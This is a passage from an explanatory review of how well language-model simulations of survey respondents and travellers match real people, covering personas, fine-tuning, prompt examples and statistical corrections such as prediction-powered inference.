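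Cummins used all 252 set-ups to simulate the same 85 people, who had answered two questionnaires. One measured the belief that people get what they deserve, and the other compared gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The two scores correlated at 0.26 among the real people. Among the simulated ones, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 depending on the set-up, so a psychologist could have reported a strong positive correlation, a negative one or none.

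Small changes to the set-up changed the correlation. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, full demographics and one question per request, it was 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. Random draws can't explain the whole range, because the correlation varied just as widely among set-ups at temperature 0.

With so few people, the human correlation is uncertain. When Cummins split the sample in half at random, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as a typical set-up's correlation differed from that of one half. Some set-ups came closer to the first half's correlation than the second half did, but the ones that did this most often were given few or no demographic facts, so they could hardly have been simulating those particular people. No set-up was good at everything, and those that ranked people more accurately on a questionnaire tended to be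 slightly worse at estimating the correlation between the two questionnaires.

Cummins then repeated the study in which Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 supply respondents' missing answers, and compared the links between pairs of questions in the human and simulated data. With the original GPT-3 answers, the correlation between the two sets of links was 0.72. Cummins tried 66 set-ups on 500 of the respondents. Thirteen did not produce enough usable answers, partly because some models refused to guess a person's race, age or gender. The other 53 gave correlations from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher who tried only one could have concluded that the method worked or that it failed. GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 1.5 with full information was the best set-up here but had been among the worse ones for the two questionnaires, so a set-up that worked in one published study may not work in another.

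Cummins advises researchers to decide in advance what the sample has to get right, to report results for all the plausible set-ups, and to choose one using half of the human data and test it on the other half. The test can show that the chosen set-up matched the first half by chance. For the two questionnaires, the best set-up missed the human correlation by 0.003 in the half used to choose it and by 0.38 in the other half. For the political survey, with 500 people instead of 85, the chosen set-up scored 0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the second.

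## How much local human data helps

Local data is answers or choices from the population and on the subject that researchers are studying. Cummins used it to choose between set-ups, but researchers can also use it to change the simulated answers, by putting examples in the prompt, writing personas based on real choices, fine-tuning the model, or correcting its results afterwards. These methods often bring simulated answers much closer to human ones. But anyone with local data could also fit a conventional statistical model to it, or simply report what people said, so a fair test has to include those options.

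### Personas inferred from travel choices

In the Swissmetro survey, people in Switzerland chose between the train, the car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground railway. Each person made nine choices between journeys with different prices and travel times. *Aligning LLM with human travel choices* (Liu, Li and Yin, 2025) used three parts of this survey: all nine choices of 250 people, 200 single choices by other respondents for training, and another 400 single choices for testing.

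GPT-4o first read each of the 250 people's background and choices. It then rated from 1 to 10 how much the person cared about travel time, cost, flexibility, habit, comfort and the purpose of the trip. For instance, someone who kept paying more for faster journeys would get a high rating for time and a low one for cost. These ratings became that person's persona.

For the travellers in the other two parts, GPT-4o had to borrow one of these 250 personas. The program places every traveller at a point in a four-dimensional space, according to gender, age, income and whether they usually drive or take the train. It then calculates the similarity sᵢₖ between the new traveller i and each person k, which is 1 when their points lie in the same direction. The probability of borrowing person k's persona is

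P(k | i) = exp(λ sᵢₖ) / Σⱼ exp(λ sᵢⱼ)

Liu and colleagues set λ to 40/3, so the program picks a person with a similarity of 1 about 14 times as often as one with a similarity of 0.8.

Training determines which kinds of traveller count as similar. For each of the 200 training choices, the program draws several personas, and GPT-4o predicts the choice with each one. The program then moves the points so that it will more often draw the personas that led to correct predictions, and repeats this until the points settle. The process adjusts only 12 numbers and leaves GPT-4o unchanged.

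The table compares the predictions for the 400 test choices. Total variation again measures the gap between the predicted and real shares. The F1 score measures how well a method predicts individual choices, and a perfect score is 1.

| | Train | Swissmetro | Car | Total variation | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real choices | 6.0% | 53.3% | 40.7% | | |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 3.3% | 70.0% | 26.7% | 16.7 points | 0.543 |
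| GPT-4o, few-shot | 3.5% | 65.0% | 31.5% | 11.7 points | 0.594 |
| Random persona from the same demographic group | 3.5% | 49.7% | 46.8% | 6.1 points | 0.657 |
| Persona chosen by the trained program | 4.0% | 51.7% | 44.3% | 3.6 points | 0.683 |
| Multinomial logit | 2.0% | 77.5% | 20.5% | 24.2 points | 0.606 |
| Shares in the 200 training choices | 8.0% | 56.0% | 36.0% | 4.7 points | |

Without local data, GPT-4o predicted that far too many travellers would choose Swissmetro, the fast new railway. Liu and colleagues think the model may give travel time more weight than people do. Examples in the prompt removed less than a third of the error in the predicted shares, while personas removed most of it. Even random personas from the same demographic group reduced the error to 6.1 points. The trained program cut it by another 2.5 points, but that could be luck, because the Swissmetro share can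 vary by about that much in a test of 400 choices.

The last row of the table shows that GPT-4o did little to improve the estimates of the overall shares. A planner who simply copied the shares from the 200 training choices would have been off by 4.7 points. The personas were only 1.1 points better, although they also drew on the 2,250 choices of the other 250 people.

### Why the logit model did so badly

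Multinomial logit had the worst shares in the table. This is surprising, because a logit model with a constant for each mode reproduces the shares of the sample used to estimate it. The software chooses the constant αⱼ that makes the observed choices most probable, which means setting the derivative of the log-likelihood LL to zero:

∂LL/∂αⱼ = Σᵢ (yᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ) = 0

Here yᵢⱼ is 1 if traveller i chose mode j and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢⱼ is the model's probability for that choice. Each mode's probabilities therefore add up, across travellers, to the number of people who chose it. Swissmetro's share was 59.4% among the 250 people and 56.0% in the training choices. The test choices were drawn at random from the same survey, so a logit model estimated on either sample should predict a share close to these, far from 77.5%.

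The 24.2-point error most likely arose because Liu and colleagues assigned each traveller the mode with the highest probability. If a logit model gives every traveller a 55% chance of taking Swissmetro, 38% of driving and 7% of taking the train, adding up the probabilities gives shares of 55, 38 and 7%, but counting each traveller's most likely mode gives Swissmetro 100%. The paper does not state how it calculated the shares, but its F1 scores require a single predicted mode per traveller. If it also used those predictions for the shares, the error comes from the counting method and is not evidence that language models forecast shares better than choice models.

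The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and the personas scored higher than the logit model, 0.683 to 0.606. But this logit model gives everyone the same basic preferences. A mixed logit model lets the weights on time and cost vary between people, and can learn that variation from people who made nine choices each. Liu and colleagues say their persona step resembles a mixed logit, but they did not test one. Personas were clearly a better way than examples to give GPT-4o local data, but the experiment can't show whether a planner with the same data needed GPT-4o at all.

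### Examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting is the easiest method because it needs no training. In *TransMode-LLM*, Zhang and Xu (2026) turned travel survey records into short descriptions and asked four OpenAI models how each person travelled. Including five examples in the prompt improved the accuracy of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, by up to 42.9%. This seems to be a relative gain, such as a rise from 35% to 50% correct. Zhang and Xu describe the models' accuracy as competitive with that of conventional classifiers, which suggests that the examples helped the models match those classifiers but not beat them.

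In the Montreal study of student commuters, Ahmadi and colleagues found that accuracy generally levelled off after about ten examples, and that it hardly mattered how they selected the examples. Smaller models gained the most. A few examples may be enough to give a model a rough estimate of how common each answer is, which helps less if the model can already estimate this without them.

### What an ordinary model does with the same data

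Ku and colleagues made the most direct comparison with a conventional method, in their Taiwanese election survey. The best language model was 52% accurate and a random forest was 58% accurate, so they describe the language model as reaching about 90% of the random forest's accuracy. But always guessing the most common answer would be 47% accurate, and the language model's improvement over that baseline was just under half of the random forest's.

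The random forest was also more accurate than the average of the three language models on 12 of the 13 survey subjects. The exception was which party would do most for welfare, where the language models were 67% accurate and the random forest 66%. The gap was widest on Taiwan's central political question, which asks people to place themselves on a scale from 0 for independence to 10 for unification with China. The random forest got 56% of these answers exactly right and the language models 23%. Ku and colleagues suggest that answers on this scale are hard to predict from other answers, and that safety training may make models hedge. The random forest had the advantage of being trained on hundreds of Taiwanese people's answers on the scale.

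The prompts that Ku and colleagues call zero-shot included how the population as a whole had answered each question. Someone must therefore have already asked people in Taiwan those questions, and whoever asked them would normally also have the individual answers needed to train a random forest.

The two best language models did produce more varied answers, with about 84% of the human standard deviation compared with 72% for the random forest. This advantage may come from how the predictions were made. A random forest that always gives its most likely answer loses variety for the same reason as the logit model in the Swissmetro example. Drawing answers from its probabilities would restore much of that variety but reduce accuracy somewhat.

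A conventional model can match or outperform a language model with little local data. In Montreal, Ahmadi and colleagues trained a random forest on about 74 students at a time and tested it on the rest. It only equalled the best language model at predicting which of five travel modes a student would choose. But it was right 88.8% of the time on the simpler question of whether a student would choose an active mode, compared with 79.1% for the best zero-shot result from text.

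The random forest can't predict answers to a question that nobody in its training data has answered, but a language model can use the question's wording to make a prediction. Pretraining can therefore help most when the question, product or situation is new, which is also when researchers have the least local data to check the result.

### Personas from the wrong data

A company may have plenty of data about people but none on the subject of its survey. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such data helps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys. For each demographic group, the model then answered new survey questions as 30 of these people, giving a percentage for each answer option, and the researchers averaged the results. For comparison, they gave the model only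 a single fact about the group, such as "You are Male".

On questions from the General Social Survey, the single fact gave a total variation of 0.151. Personas from shopping histories gave 0.163 and those from film reviews 0.169, which was no better than giving the model no information about the group. Results on four other surveys were mixed, but outside data rarely beat the single fact by much.

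One cause was that the model had to infer traits such as age, sex and income from the records, and often put people in the wrong group. When Lee and colleagues used people's true demographics to assign personas to groups, the error fell in all 12 combinations of source and target survey. Even then, the personas beat the single fact in only six.

Data from the target survey worked better. Lee and colleagues wrote personas from the respondents' true demographics and their answers to 80% of the General Social Survey questions, then simulated answers to the other 20%. In three runs with different questions held out, the total variation was 0.111, 0.139 and 0.153, compared with 0.131, 0.147 and 0.169 for the single fact. The personas did better than the single fact only when they included answers to at least 40% of the questions.

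These gains look small next to what a few interviews would provide. For a question with three equally popular options, the usual sampling formula implies that a random sample of 14 people from a group would miss the true shares by about 0.15 on average, about the same error as the prompts with a single fact. A sample of 18 would miss by about 0.13, about the same as the personas. Adding all of those earlier answers therefore improved the simulation about as much as interviewing 18 people per group instead of 14. This could still be worthwhile for an organisation that already has the data and wants rough answers to hundreds of new questions, but hardly for one that would have to collect it.

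### Fine-tuning on a pilot study

Researchers often run a small pilot before a full study. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, tested whether fine-tuning a model on a pilot's answers makes it a useful stand-in for the remaining participants. They used unpublished data from an experiment in which 929 Americans played robbers. A queen announced, truthfully or not, where she had placed new security measures. Participants estimated how likely it was that the measures protected the first beach, the second or both, then chose which beach to rob, if any. The experiment had eight versions, with different announcements and treasure values.

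Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a quarter of the participants from one, four or all eight versions. They chose these participants either at random or so that each ethnic group had similar numbers. Each model then simulated all 929 people. The last column of the table shows how many of the statistically significant regression coefficients in the human data were also significant, with the same sign, in the simulated data.

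| Source of answers | Different combinations of beliefs | Human effects recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 929 people | 340 | |
| GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning | 19 | 2 of 8 |
| Fine-tuned on one version, random | 374 | 0 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned on one version, balanced | 244 | 5 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned on four versions, random | 291 | 9 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned on four versions, balanced | 278 | 10 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned on eight versions, random | 308 | 7 of 13 |
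| Fine-tuned on eight versions, balanced | 338 | 9 of 13 |

Fine-tuning on data from about 30 people, a quarter of the participants in one version, was enough to make the answers varied. It also at least halved the Jensen–Shannon distance from the human beliefs in every ethnic group, although balanced sampling did not reliably help minorities. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 almost always robbed the beach it considered best protected, whereas people did so 24.7% of the time. After training on all eight versions, the models did so 23.8% and 24.4% of the time.

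The regression results were much worse. The model with the most varied beliefs recovered none of the 13 effects, so a model can give varied answers without having learned why people differ. The best model recovered ten but also found three effects that were not significant among people, and training on all eight versions gave worse results than training on four. A new sample of 929 people would not reproduce all 13 effects either, so the table somewhat overstates the models' failure. Wang and colleagues don't report how many effects a new sample would reproduce.

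The study also doesn't compare its fine-tuned models with the pilot participants' answers. A quarter of the participants across all eight versions is about 230 people, and running the regressions on their answers alone would show whether fine-tuning added anything. Wang and colleagues recommend fine-tuned models for planning, such as deciding how many participants a full study needs. But that decision mainly requires knowing how much answers vary, and 30 people are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 13% if the answers follow a bell curve.

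Pretraining seems to have added more in a study of tourists in Japan. Amano and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Tourist Trajectory Prediction using Field Experiment Data*, recorded the routes of 566 visitors to Wakayama Castle Park. They fine-tuned models on data from 453 of the visitors and predicted where the others would go next among 68 places. The study tests predictions against observed behaviour, which is rare in this research.

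| Method | Next place predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Markov model, last place only | 9.0% |
| Markov model, last five places | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 18.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 49.1% |

A Markov model predicts the next place from how often earlier visitors went there after the same place or sequence of places. With 68 places and 453 routes, most sequences of five hardly ever occur, so the model has few examples to predict from. When examples are scarce, a language model can use general knowledge, such as that people eat at midday and look for shelter in the rain. On 12 test cases in the rain, the fine-tuned Llama was right five times and the Markov model once.

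The size of the advantage is uncertain, though. Llama's prompt included the area of the park the visitor went to next, which rules out many of the 68 places, and the paper does not say whether the Markov models had this information. Amano and Yamaguchi also didn't test a random forest, which could also have used the weather, the time and the visitor's age. Fine-tuning can improve predictions about new options, as it did for Brand and colleagues' new toothpaste flavours, but their fine-tuning on laptop data made several predictions about tablets worse.

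### Correcting the result afterwards

Statistical correction leaves the model as it is and uses human answers to measure its error. Suppose a pollster has a digital twin of everyone in a population, and 62% of the twins say yes to a question. The pollster also interviews 200 people at random. Of these people 54% say yes, compared with 61% of their twins. The twins of the interviewed people are 7 points too high, so the pollster takes 7 points off the overall figure:

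62 + (54 − 61) = 55%

This method is called prediction-powered inference. Writing the same sum as 54 + (62 − 61) shows what the twins contribute. The interviews set the level of the estimate, and the twins only add one point, because their answers indicate that the 200 people happened to be slightly less inclined to say yes than the whole population (61% against 62%). If all the twins were 20 points more positive, both of their figures would rise by 20 and the estimate would still be 55%.

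How much this helps depends on ρ, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. A more general version of the estimate gives the adjustment a weight w:

estimate = Ȳ + w (F − f̄)

Ȳ is the average answer of the n people interviewed, f̄ is the average of their twins, and F is the average of all the twins. With unlimited synthetic answers, F has no sampling error, so the variance of the estimate is

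(σ_Y² + w²σ_f² − 2wρσ_Yσ_f) / n

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers. This is smallest when w = ρσ_Y/σ_f, and putting that weight into the formula gives

σ_Y² (1 − ρ²) / n

An estimate from n interviews alone has a variance of σ_Y²/n, so the corrected estimate is as precise as one from n/(1 − ρ²) interviews without twins. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.2 for twins built from more than 500 answers per person. At that correlation, a corrected estimate from 200 interviews is as precise as one from about 208 interviews alone (200/0.96).

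| Correlation between people and twins | What 200 interviews are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.59 (the best German twins) | 307 |
| 0.8 | 556 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the best weight in the example is also about 0.2, which gives an estimate of 54.2%. The simple correction, which gives 55%, uses a weight of 1. If the twins' answers vary as much as people's, the 55% estimate has 1.6 times the variance of an estimate from the interviews alone, so it is only as precise as one from 125 interviews without twins, even though it uses 200.

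This derivation applies to any prediction, not only a language model's. In Suchecki and Florès's European data, the statistical prediction, which had a correlation of 0.44, would make 200 interviews as informative as 248, while the better language model, at 0.28, would make them as informative as 217. But the statistical prediction needed thousands of earlier answers to the same questions, so the language model would be more useful for a question nobody had asked before.

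Researchers can also correct the coefficients of a choice model. *Large Language Models for Market Research* proposes an estimator for conjoint data based on transfer learning, which uses one set of data to learn about a different but related one. It uses synthetic choices as evidence of human preferences, and human choices to correct for how the two differ. The human part of the study has to include every feature the firm cares about, because human choices among laptops without a built-in projector can't show that the language model overvalues one.

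### Fine-tune first or correct afterwards?

Researchers can use human answers to fine-tune a model or to measure and correct its error. Answers used for fine-tuning are a poor measure of error, because the model will usually predict them better than it predicts other people's answers. In 2025, Krsteski and colleagues mainly studied how to divide a limited number of human answers between the two uses. According to Wang and colleagues, the study used earlier waves of panel surveys to prompt or fine-tune models, simulated a later wave, and corrected the results with a small number of human answers from that wave.

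The correction formula shows how much fine-tuning must improve the twins to justify the interviews it uses. Suppose a researcher has 200 interviews and twins with a correlation of 0.2. Using all the interviews for correction makes them worth 208. If the researcher instead uses half for fine-tuning and the correlation rises to 0.5, the remaining 100 are worth only 133. The correlation would have to rise to about 0.72 for the split to do as well, and none of the twins in the table of travel or survey results so far came close to that with a pilot of 100 people.

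Researchers can reduce the trade-off between using human answers for fine-tuning and using them for correction in two ways. They can fine-tune on answers from an earlier wave, which can't directly correct a later one, and keep all the later answers for correction. They can also use cross-fitting, in which they divide the people into several groups and predict each group's answers with a model trained on the others. This lets them use every answer for both purposes, but they have to train several models.

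A single correction for the whole population can make the estimates for some groups worse. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a result from Krsteski and colleagues in which such a correction increased the bias for women by 58.5% while reducing the bias for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7%. This happens when the model's errors differ between groups. If the twins are 14 points too high for men and exactly right for women, subtracting 7 points from everyone leaves men 7 points too high and makes women 7 points too low. Correcting each group separately avoids this but requires enough interviews from each group.

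### When the human sample is biased too

The 55% estimate assumes that the 200 people are a random sample. In practice, most people decline to take part in surveys. Tigre and Souto therefore propose a correction that also accounts for who responds, based on an established method called augmented inverse probability weighting. It needs a full list of everyone invited, including those who did not answer. For M invited people, the estimate is

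(1/M) Σᵢ [ μᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − μᵢ) ]

Here μᵢ is a statistical prediction of person i's answer that uses the language model's answer as one input. Rᵢ is 1 if the person responded and 0 if not, πᵢ is the estimated probability of responding, and Yᵢ is the person's real answer. The formula starts with a prediction for everyone and adds the prediction errors among those who responded. The error for someone with a 20% chance of responding counts five times, to represent that person and four similar people who did not respond.

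To test the method, Tigre and Souto took data sets with both human and simulated answers, hid some of the human answers, and tried to recover the average of all the human answers. One outcome was how warmly Americans felt towards each political party, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the chance of an answer being hidden depended only on recorded characteristics, the estimates were off by less than 0.03 points on average. When it depended on the answer itself, as it would if people who disliked a party were less willing to talk about it, the estimates were off by more than 5 points, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true average less than 1% of the time.

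Correcting a language model's answers with a human sample can remove the model's errors but not the sample's. This matters most for firms that buy 200 interviews from an opt-in panel, because they don't know who declined. Tigre and Souto think their correction can't be used in that case.

They also found a mistake in their own earlier correction. The term meant to adjust for the model's errors cancelled out algebraically, so it had no effect on the estimate. The method still appeared to work well because it started from the average of the human answers. Comparing the corrected estimate with one from the interviews alone would show whether the synthetic answers had contributed anything. A comparison with only the uncorrected simulation would not have exposed the mistake, since almost any estimate based on real interviews is more accurate than a badly biased model.

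Before any correction, Tigre and Souto recommend three checks:

- Do the simulated people resemble the target population? If reweighting 10,000 simulated people to match it leaves the information of fewer than 100, the researcher should stop.
- Do different language models rank the groups in roughly the same order? If the rank correlation between any two is below 0.5, the researcher should stop.
- Within each group, do human answers rise and fall with the simulated ones? The slope of human answers on simulated ones should be between 0.5 and 1.5.

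The first two checks need no human answers to the survey question, but they can only rule a simulation out. Language models often share the same errors, as they did in the survey of Silicon Valley developers, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. The third check can also miss errors. If a model overstates everybody's interest in a product by 20 points, the slope is still exactly 1. The cut-offs are rules of thumb, and the paper applies them inconsistently. It gives up on a group with a slope of 0.48 in one example, but recommends correction for slopes of 0.21 to 0.28 in another.

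Hullman and colleagues (2026), whom Ahmadi and colleagues cite, likewise warn against treating simulated answers as equivalent to evidence from people unless the simulated answers have been independently validated. The validation has to cover the task the answers will be used for. Tigre and Souto applied their checks to the digital twins in Twin-2K-500. When asked whether they would buy grocery products at given prices, the twins gave answers that correlated with the human ones at 0.86, and their overall purchase rate was 43.1%, compared with 44.1% for people. On a classic reasoning problem that many people get wrong, the correlation was about 0.39, although the twins represented the same people and ran on the same model. A retailer who had validated the twins on grocery prices would still need new human answers before using the twins to test how people respond to a misleading discount.
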